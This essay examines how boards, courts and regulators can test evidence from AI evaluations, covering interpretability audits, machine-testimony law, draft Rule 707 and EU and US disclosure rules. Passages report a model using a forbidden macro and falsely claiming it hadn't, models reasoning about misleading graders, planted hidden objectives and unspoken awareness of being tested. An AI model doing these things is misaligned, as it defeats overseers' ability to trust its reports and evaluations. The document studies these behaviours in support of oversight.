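A specialist can test an explanation by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the verbaliser's description suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

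A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random adjustment had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem reproducible on the public version of the model.

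The tool also helped trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the replies in the original language, and they later found examples of this in the training data. A board could accept this finding without trusting the tool, because an outsider with access could check the same data.

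Other findings are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes how Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Anyone reading the transcript can see the false line, but only the tool's descriptions indicate that the model was thinking about misleading a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when researchers found signs that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

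To measure how much these tools help, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask an auditor to find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an AI auditor a model with the same kind of objective. The model had learned to exploit known weaknesses in the system that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify this objective without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

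*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 14 planted behaviours in 56 models. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 by chatting and in eight out of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 out of 16 with two tools that only varied the prompts and did not look inside the model.

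The most successful tool overall also used prompting. It generated a wide range of text for the model to continue, and its success rate was 58.0%. One interpretability tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads. For a regulator with limited staff time, trying many prompts would be a sensible first step.

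Planted faults may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma, a Google model, misstated the output of a small computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts. The researchers then had an AI predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour, with and without help from three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions.

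Karvonen and colleagues think a planted fault is easier to find because it shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary fault is usually already in the text, and a tool has to reveal which part of the text produced which behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly gave a cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The researchers also found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in Anthropic's four published case studies, including the Russian one, from a description of the behaviour alone.

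Anthropic staff or fellows worked on the encouraging studies of natural language autoencoders and on both of these less favourable comparisons. That makes the criticism harder to dismiss as a competitor's, but a board should still want results from people who didn't build the tools.

A stronger reason to keep using these tools is that some questions, such as whether a model has an unwritten suspicion that it is being evaluated, have no simple test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. On ten of them, it found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the model had written nothing about being suspicious. The tool flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.

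The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they checked that the measure moved in the right direction. It tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested. A director could use such figures to see which of two tests a model finds more suspicious, but not to conclude from a figure of 20% that the model believed it was in a test a fifth of the time.

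### What an expert should disclose

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to develop shared guidelines for auditing one another's work, along with a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results. Their early suggestions include checking whether a method still produces findings when run on a random model, reporting cases where an explanation fails, and testing causal claims by intervention. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Mahale's narrower protocol has the expert list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, publish a fixed rule for turning a result into a claim, and report the flip rate, the share of the most common claim and the number of analyses that yielded nothing.

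An expert who examines a large commercial model can hardly run 15,840 analyses, but she could run a dozen. She should disclose which alternatives she tried and how her claim varied among them. She should also make a prediction before collecting new data, and report the result even if it goes against her. For run 17, her statement to the board might then read:

> We analysed run 17 in 12 ways, using different layers, dictionaries and cut-offs. Another AI model wrote the feature labels. Seven analyses pointed to the customer's plea, three to the reply limit and two to neither. We predicted that removing the plea would at least halve the number of attempted refunds. In 200 more runs of the same situation, the agent attempted a refund in 19 of 100 runs with the plea and 17 of 100 without it, so we no longer think the plea was the main cause.

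The most common answer here has a share of 58%, so it would fail Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20%. Even if all 12 analyses had agreed, the board should not have ignored the new runs, because those runs tested what the agent does and the analyses only suggested where to look.

The airline could have run this experiment without examining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues note that in their own study, too, anyone able to run the model could edit the prompt and see what happened. An expert should explain what the interpretability output adds to such a test. It may have suggested a cause that nobody had considered, or it may concern something that editing a prompt can't settle, such as an unspoken suspicion. The output matters most in the second case, but it is also hardest to check there, and the expert should tell the board so.

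Besides the diagram and the first specialist's notes, a second specialist needs the model and the exact text of run 17. With these she can recalculate the activations and choose her own layer, dictionary and labels. If her results differ from the first specialist's, she also needs his dictionary and code, and the passages used to choose his labels, to find out why. Saved activations would help, but only for the layers and tokens that were saved. The model and its exact input are therefore the closest thing to a raw record. If the airline rents its model from a supplier, it has only the input, and the supplier would have to give both specialists access to the model.

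## When a machine's output is offered without a witness

Access to the model matters even more when no witness explains its output in court. Suppose the supplier in the airline's lawsuit drops its expert and instead calls the technician who ran the tests. She hands the judge a printout showing that an AI grader passed 49,960 of the 50,000 runs.

The airline's lawyer can ask her which commands she typed, but she doesn't know why the grader passed run 17, and he can't question the grader under oath. If a language model did the grading, any explanation it gave now would be no more reliable than the agent's own after-the-fact explanation of run 17. Jurors will learn nothing from looking at the word "Pass", though they might learn something from looking at an X-ray film.

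### Roth's machine testimony

In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, the legal scholar Andrea Roth distinguishes between kinds of machine evidence. An email program passes on what a person wrote, so the jury only has to decide whether to believe that person. But when a party offers a machine's own conclusion as true, the jury has to trust the machine much as it would trust a witness.

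Courts are wary of second-hand human statements because the speaker may have lied, spoken unclearly, forgotten or misperceived something, and nobody can question her. Roth finds similar dangers in machines. Engineers can design one to give false results, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests. A learned system can develop misleading behaviour that nobody intended. A machine can also make errors because of bad assumptions, bad input or misuse. Its output can be ambiguous too. For example, a juror could easily take the grader's "Pass" on run 17 to mean that the agent had followed the policy.

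Two programs can also produce conflicting results from the same evidence. Before Oral Hillary's 2016 murder trial in upstate New York, analysts used two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, to interpret DNA from under the victim's fingernails. STRmix linked Hillary to the sample, while TrueAllele found no statistical support for a link. The judge excluded the STRmix result and later acquitted Hillary. A court that had received only the STRmix printout would not have known about the conflicting result.

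Roth wants courts to be able to accept some machine conclusions even though nobody can cross-examine a machine. Her safeguards start with rules for designing, testing and operating machines that produce evidence. Before trial, the opposing party should have access to the machine and its earlier outputs, and be able to try it with different inputs. At trial, that party could use inconsistent outputs to discredit the machine, and sometimes question the people who designed or operated it. Judges could also warn jurors about the machine's weaknesses or, for some kinds of output, require corroboration.

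Rerunning a machine can therefore partly replace cross-examination. It may work better in one respect, because a witness who has already given an answer has a reason to stick to it, while a grader given a slightly altered transcript in a new session has no record of its first verdict.

### What authentication proves

The federal rules already include a test for machine output, but a weak one. Rule 901 requires a party to support its claim about what an item is. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do so by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

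Under Rule 901(b)(9), the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate. Rule 702's test for expert testimony is stricter because the judge herself must be persuaded that the method is reliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note explaining that output which meets the expert standard automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but that the reverse is not true.

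The supplier might not need the technician, because Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to authenticate computer output with a written certificate. Such a certificate could establish that the printout came from the grader, which the airline doesn't dispute. The airline objects that the grader passed runs it should have failed, and it can still raise that objection if the supplier produces a certificate.

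### The Post Office Horizon cases

Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing.

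A branch manager accused of theft therefore needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of it. She could see the shortfall on her screen, but not Fujitsu's log of known errors or the detailed audit data that an expert might have used to trace the shortfall to its cause. In many cases the Post Office never obtained the audit data either.

About 550 managers sued the Post Office. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and that in some cases the manager appeared to have made them. Even complete audit data could therefore have misled an expert who did not know about remote access.

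An expert witness did not solve the problem. Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she was jailed in November 2010 after being convicted of stealing about £74,000. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had given evidence for the prosecution. Less than two weeks before the trial began, he had written an internal note about a bug that was producing false balances at dozens of branches. The jury never heard about the bug, which was in a newer version of Horizon than the one at Misra's branch but would have made the system look much less dependable. Misra's own expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but lacked the data to test them.

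In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others, holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions an abuse of process. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

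The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also broke its duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and it would probably have done so under a different rule of evidence. But the presumption allowed a prosecutor to rely on the computer without checking it.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, later proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs, error reports, changes and audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove the evidence was reliable. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption. It wanted to exempt routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so any reform would need a workable way to distinguish ordinary devices from software whose conclusions need proof.

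### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025, the American committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 to publish a draft Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) gives the main text. The rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion if it came from a witness. The judge could then admit the output only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's example of covered evidence was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

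The committee wanted to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by offering a machine's output without an expert witness, but it did not mean to require proof of reliability for every computer record. At its May 2026 meeting, Roth and Nicole Owens, who heads Idaho's federal defender office, distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and software that works out who the owner's key contacts are. Under that distinction, the rule would cover the AI grader's verdict but not the transcript of run 17.

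The Justice Department opposed draft Rule 707 in a letter that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published with its meeting papers. It thought the problem was largely hypothetical and feared expensive disputes over security footage, automatic logs and medical instruments. The exception for simple instruments did not reassure the department, which noted that two of the committee's three examples were thermometers and wondered about other kinds, such as those in ovens and refrigerators. It also argued that the rule would have no effect, because Rule 702 already applies to output that needs an expert and Rule 707 would not apply to output that doesn't.

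That argument doesn't address the situation the rule was meant for. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and a supplier that offers only a printout and a certificate has no witness. If the supplier calls its technician, the airline can object that she lacks the expertise to vouch for the grader, and the department is right that courts routinely consider such objections. But a judge might still admit her testimony as merely a report of what was on the screen.

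Owens argued in her own letter that machine conclusions were already reaching criminal trials through police officers and case agents who could not explain them. Trial judges often rule on such evidence without a written opinion, so the small number of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. The lack of written opinions also makes the size of the problem hard to measure. Owens added that secrecy about a commercial system should be a reason to examine its output more carefully, but in practice it can shield the output from scrutiny.

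By the deadline of 16 February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some critics feared it would make weak evidence easier to admit, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would probably encourage such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the draft but wanted an expert to establish reliability every time.

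On 7 May the committee chose a revised draft as the basis for further work. This version covers artificial intelligence instead of all machine-generated evidence, and drops the exception for simple instruments. A party would ordinarily need an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable, though other proof might suffice in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance. The committee decided not to publish this version for comment yet, and the Standing Committee, which oversees the committee, took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

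Even under the revised draft, the expert might appear only before the judge, so the jury could receive a printout without seeing an expert questioned about it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, urged the committee to consider whether an opponent could meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The committee's draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong.

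The committee held its mini-conference in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

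The grader in the airline's tests shows why the definition is difficult. Most people would call it ordinary software if it compares the final bookings with an answer key, but it is clearly AI if it sends the transcript to a language model. Either kind of grader could print the same wrong "Pass" for run 17, and the airline would need to challenge the result in both cases.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article, which proposes treating statements by AI like statements people make outside court. A police officer could then no longer tell a jury that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, unless a hearsay exception applied. The proposal seems to handle the officer's testimony well, but it may be less effective at excluding the records of a company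 that routinely grades thousands of runs, because one exception covers regularly kept business records. The airline would then have to persuade the judge that the grader's records were untrustworthy, which would be hard without access to the grader.

### Who should answer for an AI grader

Even without Rule 707, the airline can ask the judge to exclude the grader's verdicts unless the supplier calls someone who built or tested the grader. That witness should be able to say which model and instructions the grader used and which parts of each transcript it received. She should also know how the grader's verdicts compare with those of people who read the same runs.

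The committee's draft note would let an expert who can't explain a verdict instead describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. But a low overall error rate can mislead. If the airline is right that about 400 runs contain violations and the grader caught only 40, the grader misjudged about 360 of 50,000 runs. The supplier could truthfully call the grader 99.3% accurate, although it missed 90% of the violations. The witness should therefore give the error rate for the kind of violation in dispute.

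The airline should be able to run the same version of the grader, with the same instructions, on the saved transcripts. If it grades run 17 ten times and gets seven passes and three fails, the single "Pass" on the printout was partly luck. A New York court ran a similar test in *Matter of Weber*, where an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall his prompt. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

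The Justice Department objects that nobody can perfectly replicate machine-learning outputs because the machine keeps learning. But a stored version of a language model does not keep learning, and the airline can repeat the test to measure how much the model's answers vary.

Rerunning the grader won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. A grader that checks only for completed payments will pass run 17 on every attempt. The airline should therefore also be able to alter the transcript, for instance by replacing error 504 with a successful payment. If the verdict changes to "Fail", the grader based its verdict on whether the money left the account and not on the agent's attempt to send it.

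Suppliers will worry about handing over valuable software. A supplier could instead run the airline's altered transcripts itself while the airline's expert watched, though the airline would then have to reveal what it was testing. If the supplier rents the grading model from another company, the version it used may no longer be available by the time of the trial. People would then have to regrade a random sample of the transcripts, and if their grades disagreed with the model's, the judge could give the model's grades little weight.

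### Who should answer for an AI reader's summary

Suppose the supplier offers a summary written by an AI reader: "The agent attempted one forbidden refund, in run 17. There were no other attempts." The analyst who instructed the reader and checked its work should testify. She can confirm the first sentence by opening run 17 herself, so nobody has to trust the AI reader on that point. Confirming the second would require reading the other 49,999 runs, so unless she does that, she needs evidence of how often the AI reader misses an attempted refund.

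Her instructions to the reader matter too. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes litigation over a fatal factory explosion in Houston, in which the victims' lawyers obtained about 350 pages of ChatGPT history from an expert hired by the manufacturer 3M. In one prompt, he asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the blame in a $61.5 million verdict. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* quotes the expert's lawyer as saying that the expert formed his own opinions and used AI for formatting, structuring and drafting. The victims' lawyers could at least question him about the prompts, whereas a technician who had received only the finished report could not have explained them.

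Opponents can't yet count on getting such prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to produce its expert's prompts, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposed Ontario rule that would require disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts.

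The airline should get the analyst's instructions, the full log and every summary the reader produced, including the ones she discarded. Without those, the airline can't tell whether she reran the reader until it produced a summary that suited the supplier. The airline should also be able to run the same reader itself, and a different one for comparison.

It could test the claim that there were no other attempts by planting some. Its expert might take 100 clean transcripts, add a blocked refund to each, mix them back into the log and run the reader again. If the reader found only 60, the supplier could hardly rely on the reader's failure to find more real attempts. Finding all 100 would be reassuring, provided the planted attempts were as hard to spot as the one in run 17.

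## What boards may rely on and what regulators can demand

Most decisions about an AI system never reach a courtroom, where an opposing party can test an AI that reads logs by planting fake refunds in one. A board votes on a short summary, and a regulator reviews whatever file the company has sent. Both can often get more, but the law seldom requires them to ask for it.

### When a director may rely on a summary

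Delaware law matters most for directors because so many American companies, including Anthropic, incorporate in the state. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must balance investors' interests against a wider good.

Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on an outside expert who was chosen with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence.

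As worded, the section applies those two conditions only to outsiders, so a director of the airline could rely on the in-house specialist's paragraph about run 17 without asking how the airline picked the specialist. This is strange, because an employee is the reader most exposed to pressure from managers who want to launch.

Good faith is also fairly easy to show. Alexandros Rokas explains in *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that Delaware, unlike Australia, does not require directors to make their own inquiry into an expert's report. A director who should have spotted a mistake but didn't is still protected. She loses protection if she consciously disregards her duties, learns from an employee's tip that the advice is wrong, or accepts only favourable advice.

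The best-known limit on board reliance comes from *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case in which the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk did not count as a report on which the directors could rely, because the chief executive was largely uninformed about the agreement. A board might likewise be unable to rely on a manager's summary of an evaluation if the manager has read only someone else's slides.

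Section 141(e) would probably protect the airline's director if she relied on the specialist's paragraph and had never heard of the two-reply limit. It would protect her less if the outside assessor had told her about the limit and she ignored the warning. The section therefore gives a cautious director little reason to commission a second reading, since she might learn something she would then have to act on.

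### The duty to have a reporting system

By contrast, a second line of Delaware cases, based on the 1996 *Caremark* decision, can make directors liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, and judges have said such claims are possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

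The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Blue Bell, a large ice cream manufacturer, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Managers had already received test reports showing contamination at some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of those reports (Skadden, 2019). The court held that directors must at least try to put in place a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and reporting.

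In *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Stockholders had sued the directors on the company's behalf. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so the account below relies on the stockholders' allegations and company documents, and had not been tested at trial.

The 737 MAX had software that pushed its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was tilting too far up. In an internal analysis, Boeing found that a failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. But Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and so concluded that a dangerous event was almost inconceivable. A director who received only that conclusion would have needed to ask how quickly pilots were assumed to respond to discover how weak the conclusion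 was.

The directors received neither the conclusion nor the assumption. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company's main internal process for safety complaints had no link to the board. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, decided what to tell the directors and when.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A week later Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent the board a half-page email that mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator but not the flight-control software, and said the company believed the fleet was safe. The US aviation regulator soon estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment matched this, but managers kept telling the board that the plane was safe. In February 2019 the directors formally decided to delay any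 investigation of their own, and weeks later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia.

The judge let the main claims against the directors proceed. She objected that management's reports had been occasional, discretionary and "one-sided at best and false at worst". The directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

These rulings do not require a board to read test records. A summary can be part of an adequate system if it arrives on a schedule, goes to directors whose job is to consider it, and includes unfavourable results. Boeing's directors could have faced liability even if everything they were told had been true, because they had no regular way to learn what was left out.

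The court also stressed that aircraft safety was "mission critical" and that outside authorities regulated it. Refund errors are hardly mission critical for an airline. The case against directors would be much stronger at a company whose main product is a powerful AI model, especially now that several governments regulate such models.

Directors should also expect somebody to read their records later. Delaware lets stockholders inspect certain company records, and the Boeing plaintiffs obtained more than 630,000 pages before they sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery considered it reasonable to infer that favourable evidence missing from those pages did not exist. The law firm Weil Gotshal therefore advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could hand to stockholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog,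 2021). Delaware has since narrowed what stockholders can normally demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the materials given to the board. This makes the board's own file more important, because stockholders might not find the assessor's note about the two-reply limit if it never went to the directors.

### What AI companies give their boards

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an unusually detailed account of what the company's directors see. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Other employees look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should go ahead. They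 approve the report before sending it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that will elect a majority of the directors.

The directors also receive the internal feedback, which is the most useful part of the arrangement because they couldn't learn from a polished report alone which claims the company's staff had disputed. But they normally get both documents after the decision, when a doubtful director would have to reverse it instead of withholding her vote.

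As an exception, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the reporting system lets the company signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Whether to proceed in that situation is a question of values as much as evidence, and a good one for directors to decide themselves.

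A Risk Report gives a company's interpretation of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised like a legal argument. Its headings include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In the limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Directors could use the numbered claims to frame questions, but they would need someone with access to the tests to check the answers.

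Under the policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, and the Trust must approve the reviewer. A review is also compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The board or the Trust can decide that the public version omits such information, even if the chief executive disagrees. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive after the directors have discussed the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before that discussion and may later require it.

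Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the directors hear about these reports every quarter, including any that the company could not substantiate. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Boeing's board had no comparable reporting system. KSL reports that Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

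OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves more to the directors' initiative. Managers decide on safeguards after an internal safety group advises them. A board committee has broad power to review those decisions and require reports from management, but this helps only if the committee knows what to ask for.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. She said on a podcast the following May that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. According to Hagey, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only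 one.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's podcast interview by citing a law firm's review, which had concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding about the board's motive doesn't settle whether the information was accurate. If Hagey's account is right, a director with no special technical skill caught the error by asking for the record behind one sentence.

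### What European regulators can see

Regulators can't walk down the corridor and ask for the paperwork. They depend on what the law makes a company keep, send or open to inspection. The main AI rules in the European Union and three American states differ a good deal on this:

| Law or code | Main evidence about testing | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A technical file that includes test logs, mostly available on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
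| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | The company's reading, plus random samples from its tests | In use; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Published reports, and summaries sent to a state office | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits every year | Audits from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act requires the fullest file. It treats AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, though the airline's refund agent would probably fall outside those categories. Mahale quotes Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Describing that logic for a learned system requires interpretation, and competent analysts may produce conflicting interpretations. The annex also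 requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The file should therefore contain both raw records and a signed interpretation.

Under the Act's better-known logging duty, high-risk systems must automatically record events while they operate, and providers must keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months. The operating logs would show how a hiring system treated real applicants, while the test logs show how it behaved before anyone used it. A regulator who suspects that the tests were unrealistic would want to compare the two, but would have to request the operating logs before they were deleted.

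Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and keep the file ready for inspection, so authorities usually see it only if they ask. They can demand the documentation, the operating logs and the datasets used for training and testing. Source code would reveal little about a language model, and authorities can get it only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have fallen short.

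The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

A person affected by certain high-risk decisions is entitled to much less information than the regulator. Article 86, which Mahale also quotes, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She receives the company's explanation but has no right to the log equivalent to the regulator's.

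### Five random samples

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models come under separate rules, and many of them follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. In the report, the company explains how it identified and tested for serious risks, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

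It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. The company must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Under the Code, the Office can later ask for more random samples.

Five samples can't show that a problem is rare. By the formula for clean samples, with *n* = 5, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is

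1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

Even if none of the five transcripts contained an incident, almost half of the full set could still contain one. Five transcripts drawn at random from the airline's 40 would include run 17 only one time in eight.

They are much better at exposing a badly designed test. Half of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline turned out to be faulty. If someone draws five runs at random from a test like that, the chance that at least one comes from a faulty task is

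1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97.

An official would still have to notice the fault, perhaps by comparing the answer key with the airline's policy. But an afternoon's reading would give her a good chance of discovering that the headline score was unreliable, and she could then ask for several hundred more transcripts.

A company that picks its own five runs could still redraw until it liked the result. The Office could easily prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the numbers itself.

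The Code also expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not define the term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, and they get very little information about how the company built or tested it. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information, such as the company's own test results. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model, and they get comprehensive information.

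Time matters as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Evaluators without time to rerun or debug a test may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test was broken. Before giving weight to a finding that a model is safe, a regulator should therefore ask how long the evaluators had.

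### California, New York and Illinois

American states have mainly asked developers for summaries of their findings. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

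A summary of an assessment is at least two steps removed from the log, because someone at the company has interpreted the tests and someone has then condensed that interpretation. The law gives the Office no general right to demand the underlying transcripts, though the state's attorney general could seek them while investigating a violation.

Two provisions of SB 53 make summaries easier to check later. A company that redacts its published documents must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The authorities can therefore hold a company to its written statements, as with Cruise's crash reports. But they will need some reason to suspect that a statement is wrong, such as a complaint from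 an employee covered by the law's whistleblower protections.

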